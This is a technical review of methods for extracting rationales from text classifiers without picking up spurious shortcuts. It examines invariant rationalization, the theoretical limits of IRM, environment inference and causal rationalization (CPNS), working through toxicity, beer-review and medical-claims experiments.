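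Despite these gains, F1 fell from 90.1 to about 86 among tweets with neutral identity words. Since false positives also fell in this group, the lower F1 means that InvRat missed more toxic tweets. The figures for offensive identity words are very uncertain. They are all consistent with a test set containing just 14 non-toxic tweets of this kind, and if so, the drop from 81.0% to 71.4% is little more than one tweet.

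It is also unclear how much the invariance penalty contributed, because the comparison has no extractor trained without it. Training with the dialect environments, which are defined without regard to identity words, reduced false positives for those words exactly as much as training with the lexical environments. For the InvRat models, Chuang and colleagues also chose the saved version with the lowest validation false-positive rate among those within three points of the best F1. They do not describe doing this for the ordinary classifier, so some of the improvement may come from the selection rule.

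They compared InvRat with results from an earlier study that used the larger RoBERTa-large. The LMixin methods train the classifier alongside a second model given only the biased features, so that the classifier learns what those features cannot explain. LMixin cut the false positive rate on swear words from 64.7% to 43.7%, a much larger reduction than InvRat's, but F1 fell from 92.3 to 85.6. Other methods train on a chosen third of the tweets. The best of these for AAE lowered its false positive rate from 16.8% to 13.7% and slightly raised F1, to 92.6. InvRat's best result is for neutral identity words, where the lowest rate among the other methods was 5.9%.

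The published rationales are hard to interpret as reasons for the predictions. In one tweet, the writer asks what, other than children, keeps people from the sex life they want. The ordinary classifier labels it toxic, while InvRat selects "keeps" and labels it non-toxic. For a tweet about a shark washed up by a cyclone, InvRat selects no words, and the predictor still outputs "non-toxic", so the selector in effect determines the label and a reader cannot see why.

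Building environments from the text itself also creates a theoretical problem. If the rationale contains the word "gay", it shows that the tweet is in the identity-word environment, so the environment label adds no information and Y ⊥ E | Z holds no matter how unfairly the predictor treats the word. Leaving the word out can increase the penalty if tweets in that environment are toxic more often than their other words suggest. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) make the underlying limit explicit in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*: invariance compares environments only at values of the representation that occur in both. The ideal constraint therefore does not explain why the lexical version reduced false positives. Dialect environments have less of this problem because a few selected words rarely identify a dialect with certainty.

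### Shortcuts of equal strength

A shortcut with the same strength in every environment passes the test. Suppose the punctuation mark in the film reviews had matched the label 80% of the time in both environments, instead of 90% in one and 70% in the other. The mark's MMI score on the pooled data would be the same, but knowing the environment would no longer improve predictions from the mark. The table gives the ideal losses for a rationale consisting of the mark alone.

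| Strength in the two environments | Environment-agnostic loss | Environment-aware loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 70% | 0.500 | 0.468 | 0.032 |
| 85% and 75% | 0.500 | 0.493 | 0.008 |
| 82% and 78% | 0.500 | 0.499 | 0.001 |
| 80% and 80% | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 |

Halving the difference in strength cuts the gap to about a quarter, so even moderate differences give a weak signal. When the strengths are equal, the penalty is zero for any λ, and more reviews from the same two environments would not change that. If people who like a beer's smell also praise its palate equally often for every brand, splitting the reviews by brand does not reveal that the palate sentence is spurious.

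### A shortcut selected together with the cause

In the beer example, the constraint does not exclude the overall sentence X₂ if the selector takes it together with the smell sentence X₁. When both sentences are positive, Bayes' rule gives

P(Y = 1 | X₁ = 1, X₂ = 1) = (0.9 × 0.9) / (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) = 0.81 / 0.82 ≈ 0.988

The environments differ only in the share of positive smell sentences, which does not appear in this formula. The probability is therefore 0.988 in both environments. If the sentences disagree, it is exactly one half in both.

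The pair {X₁, X₂} thus satisfies Y ⊥ E | Z, and a selector allowed two sentences will choose both to reduce its loss. The pair is right 90% of the time, the same as one sentence alone. Its loss is lower because it gives better probabilities, which are near certainty when the sentences agree and 50/50 when they disagree.

If the overall sentence always contradicts the score in the test data, the predictor that uses both sentences is right only 45% of the time and its loss rises to 1.06, while the predictor that uses only the smell sentence is still right 90% of the time. This example shows that the training criterion need not select X₁, which is consistent with the theorem of Chang and colleagues that X₁ has the lowest worst-case loss.

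Environments that also differ in P(X₂|Y) can expose X₂. Suppose the overall sentence matches the score 90% of the time in one environment and 70% in the other, with everything else equal. The pair then has an environment-agnostic loss of 0.252 and a gap of 0.016. With h(t) = t, the selector chooses the smell sentence alone once λ exceeds about 4.7. The punctuation experiment varied the shortcut this way, which helps to explain its clean result. Limiting the selection to one sentence also excludes the pair, but in real text nobody knows in advance how long the true reason is.

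### When the true rationale fails the test

The constraint also assumes that the environment never affects the label directly. Suppose fans of one brand care less about smell, so that the smell score matches the smell sentence in 70% of that brand's reviews and 90% of the other's. The true rationale now has the same loss and gap as the punctuation mark, 0.500 and 0.032. An empty rationale has a higher loss, 0.693, but no gap, so it achieves a lower objective once λ exceeds about 5.9. The strong penalty needed in the previous example would therefore remove the correct rationale here.

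This could happen with toxic language if annotators judge the same words more harshly in tweets written in AAE. The dialect would then influence the label. InvRat would penalize selecting genuinely toxic words because their relation to the label would differ by dialect, and F1 would measure agreement with biased labels.

Grunenwald and colleagues describe a less obvious case, in which the label produces the text. For instance, a reviewer who already likes a film chooses words to express that opinion. Those words are effects of the label, so their relation to it shifts with the share of good scores, as it did for the overall sentence in the beer example. Even a sentence that directly expresses the reviewer's judgment therefore fails the test if that share differs between environments. Chang and colleagues avoided this in their beer experiment by using equal numbers of good and bad ratings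 in each environment.

### Too few environments

Even when the shortcuts vary across environments and the label mechanism does not, there may be too few environments to tell the two apart. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) studies this problem in a simple model. The label y is +1 or −1. Each example has invariant features, normally distributed around y·μ_c in every environment, and d environmental features, normally distributed around y·μₑ, where μₑ differs between environments. The learner observes a function of all these features, from which it could in principle recover them.

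If that function is linear, the threshold is d environments (their Theorem 5.1). With more than d environments and under mild conditions, any useful linear representation that satisfies IRM's constraint ignores the environmental features. With d or fewer environments and linearly independent means, some representation that uses the environmental features also satisfies the constraint and has a lower loss than the best invariant predictor.

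Unstable shortcuts can look invariant in combination because their changes across environments cancel out. For example, two environmental features with variance 1 might have means for y = +1 of 0.9 and 0.3 in one environment and 0.3 and 0.9 in the other. Each feature alone is unstable, but their sum has mean 1.2 in both environments. The best prediction from the sum is the same in both, so the sum looks invariant. In new data, both features' correlations with the label could reverse.

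Rosenfeld and colleagues also show (Theorem 5.3) that a predictor using only such a combination of environmental features can make fewer errors than the best invariant predictor in every environment where the combined shortcut is strong enough. In their simulations, this remained possible until the number of environments reached roughly the number of environmental features minus the number of invariant ones. Text has thousands of potential shortcuts, while InvRat's experiments used two or four environments.

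This problem affects the conditional-independence constraint as well as IRM's gradient penalty, because the whole distribution of the label given the sum is the same in each environment. A selector has less freedom than a general representation, since it can only keep or delete features. If it keeps both shortcuts, the environment-aware predictor can weight them differently in each environment and reveal the problem. But a selector can also produce the cancellation through its choice of which features to keep.

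Suppose each review has two inserted marks. The first matches the label in 90% of reviews in one environment and 70% in the other, and these rates are reversed for the second. The marks are independent given the label. The selector keeps the first mark when both point to the same label, and keeps nothing otherwise. In both environments, both marks are right in 63% of reviews and both are wrong in 3%, so a mark that appears in the rationale is right 95% of the time. An empty rationale gives the predictor no information about the label in either environment. The gap is therefore zero, although the rationale contains only an unstable shortcut.

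Real shortcuts would rarely balance so exactly. Kamath and colleagues prove that if the set of possible inputs is finite and the environments vary regularly enough, almost any two distinct environments are enough to identify what is exactly invariant across all of them. But a near-cancellation leaves a gap close to zero, which a finite dataset may not reveal.

With a nonlinear function, adding environments may not help much either. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a representation that drops the environmental features for examples close to the training data and keeps them for all others. In training, a predictor using it differs from the ideal invariant predictor on at most about 4 in a million examples, given 100 environmental features and a typical setting of the construction. But in an environment far enough from the training environments, it behaves like an ordinarily trained model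 on almost every example. If the shortcuts reverse strongly enough there, its error rate exceeds 97% minus a small correction.

This result also applies to InvRat. The environment label can help only on the few examples where the representation keeps the environmental features, so the gap is almost zero. If the features are words, the construction is itself a selector that deletes shortcuts from familiar texts and keeps them in unfamiliar ones. The theorem shows that such a solution exists and that the objective hardly penalizes it, but not that training will find it.

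### A failure of the gradient penalty alone

Kamath and colleagues found a failure specific to IRM's practical penalty. In their example, the label, a stable feature X₁ and a shortcut X₂ each take the value +1 or −1. X₁ differs from the label 10% of the time in every environment. X₂ differs from it 20% of the time in one training environment, 25% in the other, and 90% in the test environment. The table gives the squared-error losses with unlimited data.

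| Training method | First environment | Second environment | Test environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Exact invariance | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Gradient penalty at full strength | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

The gradient penalty makes the model rely on the shortcut more than ordinary training does. The penalty checks only whether rescaling all predictions by the same factor would improve them, so errors in opposite directions can cancel. When both features are +1, the penalized model predicts 0.956, while the average labels in the two training environments are 0.946 and 0.929. When only X₁ is +1, it predicts 0.294, while the average labels are 0.385 and 0.500. The first prediction is too high and the second too low, so no single rescaling would help in either environment. Adding more environments in which X₂ is wrong less than 28% of the time does not change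 the solution.

InvRat's constraint does not have this fault. Its environment-aware predictor can correct each case separately, so a rationale containing both features would produce a positive gap. When Kamath and colleagues trained neural networks on colored digits with the same error rates, the gradient penalty did about as badly as ordinary training.

Two of their other results do apply to InvRat. In one example, each of two features is invariant on its own, but the two together are not. Training selects the second feature because it is informative more often in the training environments and so has the lower loss. In other environments, the second feature may be almost always neutral and predict hardly better than a constant guess, while the first would have kept the same loss everywhere. A rationale can therefore satisfy the constraint in every possible environment and still be the wrong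 choice for new data.

The other result concerns finite samples, in which even a truly invariant feature has slightly different error rates in each environment. When Kamath and colleagues changed the rates in a three-environment example by at most half a percentage point, the only predictor that satisfied the gradient condition exactly was the one that outputs zero for every input. An exact independence constraint is just as sensitive to small changes, so λ has to be set to allow small gaps. Kamath and colleagues know of no principled way to choose it.

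### Tests on several kinds of text shortcut

These results show what can go wrong, not how often it does. Grunenwald and colleagues, whose classifiers have no selector, tested the gradient penalty on three kinds of shortcut:

- **Label-generated:** After randomly changing 20% of the labels, they inserted a word that depended on the label, such as "moon" or "sun", before common words like "the" and "of".
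- **Confounding:** A hidden variable influenced the label, and an inserted word copied that variable with an error rate of 1% in one training environment and 10% in the other. In the test data the copy was always wrong.
- **Selection bias:** They kept more of the examples in which some feature agreed with the label, 70% in one environment and 90% in the other. For film plots, the feature was the length of the description.

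The table shows accuracy in percent on test data with the shortcut reversed, first for ordinary training and then for IRM.

| Shortcut | Book reviews | News articles | Film plots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label-generated | 11.7 / 67.2 | 41.7 / 79.8 | 14.7 / 72.8 |
| Confounding | 50.1 / 63.8 | 24.4 / 69.9 | 62.2 / 69.1 |
| Selection bias | 54.4 / 72.1 | 75.6 / 83.6 | 20.9 / 70.1 |

IRM's advantage tended to grow as the shortcut's strength differed more between the training environments. When the strength was the same, IRM couldn't detect the shortcut and amounted to ordinary training, as the punctuation example predicts. IRM's advantage also depended on label noise. In the search used to set λ, on news articles with label-generated shortcuts, ordinary training scored 80.7% with no noise and 30.9% with 25% noise, while IRM with λ = 100 scored 73.3% and 80.5%. With clean labels, the ordinary classifier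 relied less on the shortcut and did better than IRM.

The confounding result is less secure than it appears in the main table. In the same search, ordinary training beat IRM in all twelve confounding settings. The researchers also chose λ by accuracy on the shifted data, which is impossible when the future shift is unknown.

They then used a correlation already present in real text. *Bias in Bios* is a collection of 397,000 online biographies labelled with profession and gender. For ten pairs of professions, they sampled the biographies so that gender matched the typical gender of the profession 99% of the time in one environment and 80% in the other, then reversed this correlation in the test set. IRM improved accuracy on every pair and raised the average from 43.4% to 78.8%. But IRM reached only 47.1% on attorneys and paralegals, which is below chance, so it had not fully removed the shortcut.

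The last test inserted actors' names into film reviews, usually Morgan Freeman in positive reviews and Adam Sandler in negative ones. When the name contradicted the review, IRM with λ = 100 reached 67.1% accuracy and ordinary training 57.4%. On reviews without inserted names, IRM was less accurate than ordinary training (71.6% against 75.9%). A weaker penalty, λ = 10, gave a small gain in overall accuracy but left the model much more sensitive to the names.

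In nearly all these tests, the researchers knew the shortcut and built environments in which its strength differed. Grunenwald and colleagues cite earlier work on natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. In that work, IRM helped little when the environments were genres of text and more when they differed in a known bias.

### Inferring environments

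When a dataset has no environment labels, an algorithm can try to infer them from the mistakes of an ordinary model. In *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel, 2020), the method has three steps:

1. Train a reference model for accuracy alone, in the hope that it relies on the shortcut.
2. Keep that model fixed and divide the training examples into two environments so that its predictions violate invariance as strongly as possible.
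3. Train a new model on the two inferred environments with a method that needs environment labels.

If the reference model relies entirely on the shortcut, one ideal division puts the examples where the shortcut agrees with the label in one environment and the rest in the other. For a punctuation mark that matches the label 80% of the time, the environment and the mark together then determine the label exactly. The gap for a rationale containing only the mark rises to 0.500, compared with 0.032 for the environments in the film-review experiment.

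Creager and colleagues again tested the method on toxicity detection, using 269,038 online comments. The inferred environments corresponded to the comments the reference model classified correctly and those it misclassified. The final model was trained to minimize the loss on the environment where it performed worse, instead of using an invariance penalty. Accuracy on the identity group with the lowest accuracy rose from 61.6% to 67.0%, while average accuracy fell from 92.0% to 90.5%. A model trained with the true group labels reached 69.8% on the worst group. Choosing the method's settings still required group labels in the validation data.

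Inferring environments from a reference model fails when that model has learned the right feature. Creager and colleagues showed this with colored digits by reducing the label noise until shape predicted the label better than color. The reference model then used shape, so the inferred environments made shape look unstable and the final model did badly. Lin and colleagues proved that this ambiguity about which feature is the shortcut is unavoidable without further assumptions. The method replaces environment labels with the assumption that whatever an ordinary model learns first is the shortcut.

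Other methods divide the data differently but also need assumptions. *Environment Diversification with Multi-head Neural Network for Invariant Learning* (2023) describes HRM, which groups the examples into clusters and alternates between improving the clusters and training an invariant predictor. *Invariance Pair Guidance* (Surner, Khelil and Bothmann, 2025) replaces environments with a small set of image pairs that differ only in the shortcut, such as the same digit in two colors.

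## Selecting words by their causal effect on the label

Methods that compare environments need a dataset divided into suitable groups, which most datasets lack. In *Towards Trustworthy Explanation*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues propose causal rationalization, which needs only one environment. It removes words from the rationale one at a time and measures how much the probability of the correct label falls. Training rewards rationales in which removing any word lowers that probability. The reward is based on a formal definition of causation, but it is calculated with probabilities from the extractor's own predictor.

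### A causal model of labelling

The method starts from a structural causal model of a person who labels a text in two steps. Reading a beer review, the person first marks the words that express an opinion about the smell, then returns to the marked words and decides on a label. With X for the text, m for the mask and Y for the label, the model is

X = f(N_X)
m = g(X, N_m)
Y = h(m ⊙ X, N_Y)

where each N is random noise and the functions f, g and h are unknown. Unmarked words do not appear in the last line, so they cannot affect the label. An intervention in this model changes the mask and leaves the text alone: the review stays as it is, and someone changes which of its words count.

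### Necessity and sufficiency

The definitions go back to work on a single cause and a single effect, each either present or absent. *Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013) defines three quantities, illustrated here with an exposure and a disease. The probability of necessity is the chance that someone who was exposed and fell ill would have stayed healthy without the exposure. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that someone who was unexposed and healthy would have fallen ill if exposed. The probability of necessity and sufficiency is the chance, across the whole population, that a person would fall ill with the exposure and stay healthy without it.

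Wang and Jordan (2021), in *Desiderata for Representation Learning*, applied the combined probability to the features that a model learns, as a measure of whether they are both non-spurious and free of redundancy. Zhang and colleagues apply all three to rationales, with the choice of mask in place of the exposure. Let s be a particular mask, Y(s) the label that would result if someone set the mask to s, and Y(not s) the label under a different mask. For a text x and a label y:

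- **Sufficiency (PS)** is the probability that s would have produced y in a case where the mask and the label were both different: P(Y(s) = y | m ≠ s, Y ≠ y, X = x).
- **Necessity (PN)** is the probability that y would have disappeared under another mask, in a case where s and y both occurred: P(Y(not s) ≠ y | m = s, Y = y, X = x).
- **Necessity and sufficiency (PNS)** is the probability that s would produce y and another mask would not: P(Y(s) = y and Y(not s) ≠ y | X = x).

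"Another mask" can mean many things. A rationale of r words has 2ʳ − 1 versions with at least one word missing, which is 511 for a nine-word rationale. The method therefore considers one word at a time. Write s∖j for the mask s with word j deselected. The conditional probability of necessity and sufficiency (CPNS) of word j is the probability that the label would be y with the word in the rationale and something else without it, while the other selected words stay in place:

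CPNSⱼ = P(Y(s) = y and Y(s∖j) ≠ y | X = x)

The score of the whole rationale is the geometric mean over its r words:

CPNS = (CPNS₁ × CPNS₂ × … × CPNSᵣ)^(1/r)

Without the root, long rationales would score lower merely because their scores would be products of more numbers below 1. A geometric mean also falls to zero if a single word has no effect, which strongly discourages filler.

### From counterfactuals to two predictions

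Nobody can observe the same act of labelling both with and without a word. To estimate CPNSⱼ from data, Zhang and colleagues use three assumptions:

- **Consistency:** if the mask in fact was s, the observed label is Y(s).
- **Ignorability:** once the text is known, the choice of mask carries no further information about what the label would be under each mask. No hidden factor may influence both.
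- **Monotonicity:** removing word j never turns a wrong label into the correct one.

Under all three, CPNSⱼ equals a difference between two ordinary conditional probabilities:

CPNSⱼ = P(Y = y | m = s, X = x) − P(Y = y | m = s∖j, X = x)

The label can be y both with and without the word, only with it, only without it, or in neither case. The first probability in the formula is the combined share of "both" and "only with" cases, and the second is the combined share of "both" and "only without" cases. Subtracting the second from the first leaves the share of "only with" minus the share of "only without". Monotonicity rules out "only without" cases, so the difference equals the share of "only with", which is CPNSⱼ.

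If monotonicity fails, the difference is too small by the share of "only without" cases. It is then a lower bound, and since a probability cannot be negative, the bound is

max[0, P(Y = y | m = s, X = x) − P(Y = y | m = s∖j, X = x)]

This bound can miss much of a word's effect. Some annotators may read "funk" in a beer review as praise and others as a complaint. If the word raised the score for half of them and lowered it for the other half, the difference would be zero even though the word affected every annotator's score. Zhang and colleagues train with the lower bound because they do not expect monotonicity to hold throughout training.

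### A rationale of three words

Suppose a review describes a rancid smell, like swamp gas, and its smell score is bad. The selector has chosen "smell", "rancid" and "swamp", and the predictor gives these invented probabilities:

| Words in the rationale | Probability of "bad" | Effect of the missing word |
|---|---|---|
| smell, rancid, swamp | 0.95 | |
| smell, swamp | 0.60 | rancid: 0.35 |
| smell, rancid | 0.80 | swamp: 0.15 |
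| rancid, swamp | 0.93 | smell: 0.02 |

Assuming monotonicity, the CPNS of "rancid" is 0.35. Without that assumption, it lies between 0.35 and 0.40. The upper bound, from Tian and Pearl, is the probability that the label is not "bad" when the word is removed. The geometric mean of the three effects is 0.10, well below their arithmetic mean of 0.17, because the effect of "smell" is so small.

Testing words one at a time underestimates their effect when they repeat each other. If either "rancid" or "swamp" were enough for the predictor, removing one might lower the probability only from 0.95 to 0.94. Each word would then score 0.01, even if removing both lowered the probability to 0.50. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this problem, saying that the mean approximates the effect of the whole rationale if words do not interact or if their interactions are uniform across texts. This is a strong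 condition because evaluative language is full of repetition.

### The training algorithm

The extractor has the usual selector and predictor. For each training text, the algorithm works as follows:

1. The selector samples a mask, and the predictor estimates the label from the selected words.
2. The algorithm picks some of the selected words at random, as many as 5% of the text's length. For a review of 90 words, this means four or five.
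3. It deselects each of these words in turn, with the others in place, and runs the predictor again.
4. It subtracts the new probability of the correct label from the original one and replaces negative results with zero. This gives an estimate of each word's CPNS.
5. It updates both networks to lower the loss

cross-entropy + λ × (sparsity penalty) − μ × average of log(CPNSⱼ + 1)

The last term is the new one, with μ set to 0.1 in the main experiments. Adding 1 keeps the logarithm finite when a word has no effect. The size of this constant influences the optimisation, although Zhang and colleagues state that it doesn't. In the example above, the average of log(CPNSⱼ + 1) is 0.153. A rationale whose three words each had an effect of 0.15 would have a higher geometric mean (0.15 against 0.10) but a lower average logarithm (0.140), so training would favour the rationale with the filler word.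 For small effects, log(1 + x) is close to x, so in practice the method rewards a high ordinary average, or something near it, and a useless word lowers the score much less than the definition of CPNS implies.

Because step 5 also trains the predictor on the reward, the predictor can increase the reward by becoming less confident whenever a word is missing, even if the selector keeps choosing the same words. The algorithm tests only words already in the rationale, so the new term does not reward the selector for adding a relevant word it left out.

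### Beer reviews with an injected mark

To test the method against a shortcut, Zhang and colleagues built the Beer-Spurious dataset. It adapts the punctuation test from the film reviews, adding a mark at the start of the first sentence that matches the label 80% of the time. Since first sentences are mostly about appearance, the experiment covers only aroma and palate. Only the training and validation reviews contain the marks, so the shortcut is absent from the 200 test reviews, whereas in the film-review test it indicated the wrong label.

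All the extractors use BERT-base for both networks and select 10% of the words, about nine per review. Among the comparison methods, the bottleneck extractor has the same sparsity penalty as causal rationalization but lacks the causal term, so comparing the two isolates that term's effect. Folded rationalization makes the selector and the predictor share one text encoder. The table gives averages over five runs, with standard deviations in brackets. The first two columns show how often the rationale contained the injected mark on validation reviews, and the other two show accuracy on the clean test reviews, all in percent.

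| Method | Mark selected, aroma | Mark selected, palate | Accuracy, aroma | Accuracy, palate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain extractor | 97.4 (3.0) | 55.7 (1.9) | 79.0 (1.0) | 72.0 (2.2) |
| Bottleneck | 97.6 (5.3) | 23.2 (1.6) | 80.2 (1.8) | 75.2 (3.8) |
| Folded | 41.2 (2.2) | 11.6 (3.1) | 84.5 (1.0) | 76.2 (3.5) |
| InvRat | 40.3 (3.1) | 7.2 (1.7) | 84.0 (1.5) | 76.5 (3.6) |
| Causal rationalization | 37.9 (0.7) | 3.0 (1.1) | 85.0 (2.1) | 73.0 (2.3) |

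The causal term clearly changes what the selector chooses. Adding it to the bottleneck extractor cuts the share of selected marks from 97.6% to 37.9% on aroma and from 23.2% to 3.0% on palate. The advantage over InvRat is less certain. On aroma it is 2.4 points, which is smaller than the standard deviation of InvRat's runs. On palate it is 4.2 points, which is large compared with the variation, but InvRat was 3.5 points more accurate there. That accuracy gap amounts to seven of the 200 test reviews, so it could be chance too.

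InvRat's penalty may also have had little to detect in the re-run, because nothing in how the environments were formed makes the mark more reliable in one than in the other. In the film-review test of Chang and colleagues, the strength of the mark differed between the environments, while Beer-Spurious has a single strength of 0.8. Its environments are based on the ratings of the other aspects, as in the original beer experiment, but the public data that Zhang and colleagues used contain only one rating per review. They therefore trained models to predict the missing ratings from the text and formed the environments from these predictions. The penalty could still react if good ratings were more common in one environment, because the mark is an effect of the label. This is one possible reason InvRat did so much better than the plain extractor. The comparison is weak evidence of how InvRat performs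 with environments suited to the shortcut.

Selecting the mark also reduced accuracy surprisingly little. The plain extractor lost 3.4 points on aroma and 2.0 on palate compared with training on the same reviews without marks. Causal rationalization lost 1.6 and 2.7, and InvRat lost 0.3 on each. A nine-word rationale has room for both the mark and words about the beer, and a missing mark does not mislead the predictor. Beer-Spurious is therefore much better evidence about which words the extractors select than about whether their predictions are robust.

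### Ordinary reviews and medical claims

On beer reviews without injected marks, causal rationalization matched the gold rationales most closely in the main comparison. The table gives F1, then accuracy, in percent. Its last row comes from an appendix in which Zhang and colleagues retrained the folded extractor with a lower learning rate.

| Method | Appearance | Aroma | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
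| Plain extractor | 20.0 / 91.0 | 27.6 / 82.4 | 22.8 / 74.0 |
| Bottleneck | 26.8 / 92.2 | 30.1 / 83.5 | 23.6 / 74.3 |
| InvRat | 26.7 / 94.0 | 28.3 / 84.3 | 23.8 / 76.8 |
| Causal rationalization | 28.0 / 93.1 | 39.0 / 86.6 | 26.5 / 75.7 |
| Folded | 23.7 / 94.5 | 28.0 / 86.0 | 22.4 / 77.0 |
| Folded, retuned | 26.3 / 90.0 | 35.4 / 81.7 | 31.8 / 80.0 |

Only the aroma gain is large. For appearance, the lead over the bottleneck extractor is 1.2 points, about as much as scores vary between runs. All the F1 scores are low partly because the models select only 10% of the text, while the gold rationales cover 13% to 19%. Even with that limit, a perfect selection for appearance would score about 68.

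On Beer-Spurious, halving the folded extractor's training time raised its F1 to 39.0 on aroma and 32.6 on palate, compared with 37.8 and 23.8 for causal rationalization. Its accuracy was lower and very unstable on aroma (78.0%, with a standard deviation of 9.1), but higher on palate (76.3% against 73.0%). The folded extractor has no causal criterion, so differences of this size can come from training settings alone.

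A penalty for scattered selections raised the F1 of causal rationalization to 39.0, 49.1 and 38.1 on the three aspects, still the best in that comparison. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Is the MMI Criterion Necessary for Interpretability?*, later reported 54.6 on appearance and 55.1 on aroma for their own BERT extractor, although the appearance figure varied widely between runs (standard deviation 8.8). They also object that testing each word separately is feasible only for very short texts. That overstates the problem, since Zhang and colleagues ran the method on hotel reviews averaging 709 words, where its F1 of 36.9 was slightly above the next best extractor's 35.3. But testing 5% of the words in such a review takes about 35 extra passes through the predictor. Zhang and colleagues excluded beer reviews of more than 120 words to save computation, and they name poor scaling as the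 method's main limitation.

The last dataset consists of medical claims from 10,000 patients with geographic atrophy, a disease of the retina, and 30,000 patients without it. The task is to identify the patients with the disease from their diagnosis and treatment codes, about 122 per patient. Selecting 5% of the codes, causal rationalization reached an area under the curve of 84.3, where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. The other extractors scored between 83.3 and 84.2, so all the methods predicted about equally well.

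These data have no gold rationales, and the evidence that the selected codes are better explanations comes from a discussion of individual patients. In one record, causal rationalization selected visual field defects, atrial fibrillation and type 1 diabetes, which Zhang and colleagues describe as strong risk factors. It also selected hip pain and erectile dysfunction. The other extractors selected diabetes too. The causal model fits this task badly. An annotator's label may depend on the words the annotator marked, but the state of a patient's retina doesn't depend on the codes in an insurance claim, so deleting the diabetes code would change the prediction without changing the disease.

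### An effect on the prediction or on the label

The same distinction applies to the beer reviews. The theorem uses the annotator's mask, which no dataset records. The algorithm substitutes the selector's mask and uses the predictor's output for both probabilities. Deselecting a word then intervenes on the model and correctly measures the word's effect on the prediction, but it measures the effect on the label only if the predictor responds to missing words as the annotator would.

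The experimenters inserted the punctuation marks after the reviewers had rated the beers, so the marks have no effect on the ratings. A predictor that relies on a mark can still give it a positive estimated CPNS. Suppose good and bad ratings are equally common, the rationale is the mark alone, and the mark matches the label 80% of the time. A well-trained predictor gives the label indicated by the mark a probability of 0.8, and 0.5 when the mark is removed. The estimated CPNS is 0.30 in the 80% of reviews where the mark matches the label and zero in the rest, for an average of 0.24. By the same calculation, a word that matches the label 90% of the time scores 0.36. The word scores higher only because it predicts the label better, and MMI would select it for the same reason. If the mark matched the label 95% of the time, it would score 0.43 and be selected over the word under both criteria.

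Selecting the word and the mark together lowers the mark's score, but not to zero. If the two are independent given the label, the average scores are 0.21 for the word and 0.07 for the mark. The mark can even score highest if two words always occur together, so that either gives the predictor as much information as both. When both words and the mark point to the correct label, the predictor gives that label a probability of 0.973. Removing one word changes nothing because the other remains, but removing the mark lowers the probability to 0.900, so only the mark has a positive CPNS.

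Zhang and colleagues support the criterion with a simulation in which it finds the right features. Two features, X₁ and X₂, determine the label completely, and a third is a noisy copy of X₁. Among all subsets, {X₁, X₂} has the highest average CPNS, both on data like the training data and after a change in how X₁ and X₂ vary together. But the simulation fits a new model for every subset, whereas the algorithm uses one predictor for both full and reduced rationales. The third feature also adds no information once X₁ and X₂ are known, whereas the mark in Beer-Spurious is an effect of the label and so adds information whenever the words leave any doubt. The mark also doesn't fit the causal model of labelling, in which the text comes before the label.

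They argue that the criterion captures causation because the annotator's true selection causes the label. Changing that selection should therefore change the label, so it should have a high PNS, and they expect the extractor to find it. This argument shows that true rationales should score well, but it doesn't show that shortcuts score badly, and a method that relies on high scores needs both claims. Tian and Pearl give a related warning that the same kind of difference in epidemiology is purely statistical until someone justifies the causal assumptions behind it.

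A low CPNS did not always go with selecting the shortcut. The folded extractor had the lowest CPNS on ordinary beer reviews, yet on Beer-Spurious it selected far fewer of the spurious marks than the plain and bottleneck extractors. Zhang and colleagues reply that CPNS is not the only sign of a good model, and that the folded extractor may select more cautiously, missing necessary words as well as spurious ones. Caution is a doubtful explanation, because every method had to select 10% of the words in these evaluations. Their own extractor had the highest CPNS, but as they note, it was trained to achieve a high CPNS.

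The causal term may have reduced the selection of marks so much because it helped the selector escape from a poor starting point. Beer-Spurious was modelled on a test in *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization*, which deliberately kept the mark less predictive than the true rationale. Even so, at a strength of 0.8 the plain extractor chose the sentence with the mark in 99.9% of aroma reviews and 100% of palate reviews. An extractor with a second predictor, which reads the whole text through attention weights, chose it in just under 30% of both. That extractor has no causal criterion and improves only the training. A reward for words with large individual effects could similarly push the selector away from a weak shortcut.

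This explanation is less convincing for palate in the BERT experiments. Most of the extractors reached only 74% to 77% accuracy on ordinary palate reviews, so a mark that is right 80% of the time may have been the better predictor. Yet all of them selected the mark less often than they did on aroma. Zhang and colleagues report this difference but do not explain it. A test using a mark that predicts the label much better than the words can would show whether the criterion rejects shortcuts or only favors stronger predictors.

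Cai, the senior author of the 2023 paper, has since addressed the gap between prediction and causal inference with Zhang. *Text Rationalization for Robust Causal Effect Estimation* (Zhang and Cai, 2025) describes the earlier work as mainly concerned with prediction. It studies how to estimate the effect of a treatment, such as intravenous fluids for patients at risk of sepsis, when clinical notes record facts that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. The method selects words from the notes, predicts treatment and outcome from those words, and checks whether the remaining errors are independent. If they are not, the selection has probably left out something that affects both. The data can therefore provide evidence against a choice of words, whereas CPNS has no comparable check.

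Zhang and Cai also list positivity, an assumption absent from the CPNS theorem. It requires that patients with the same relevant history could have received either treatment, since otherwise there is nothing to compare. For rationales, it would require that an annotator reading the same review could have used either the mask s or the mask s∖j. A dataset with one label per review and no record of the annotator's mask cannot show whether this holds, and the predictor has to extrapolate to the missing case.

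## Removing confounding without environments: adjustment, separation and counterfactual text

A good brewery tends to make beers that both smell and taste good. The brand is then a confounder, a common cause of what reviewers write about the taste and how they score the smell, neither of which affects the other. InvRat needs data grouped by such a variable. Causal rationalization (CPNS) needs no groups, but it measures effects on the model's own predictions. Other researchers have tried to remove the confounder's influence from ungrouped data by averaging over a substitute for the confounder, searching for a rationale that makes the rest of the text uninformative, or rewriting the reviews so that the correlation disappears.

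### Backdoor adjustment

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *D-Separation for Causal Self-Explanation*, give a small example of such confounding. Its causal graph is

taste sentence T ← brand U → smell sentence S → smell score Y

Each variable is 1 (good) or 0 (bad), and half the reviews are of good brands. Each sentence matches the brand with probability 0.9, and the score matches the smell sentence with probability 0.9. The taste sentence has no effect on the score, but a good score has probability 0.756 when the taste sentence is good, compared with 0.5 overall.

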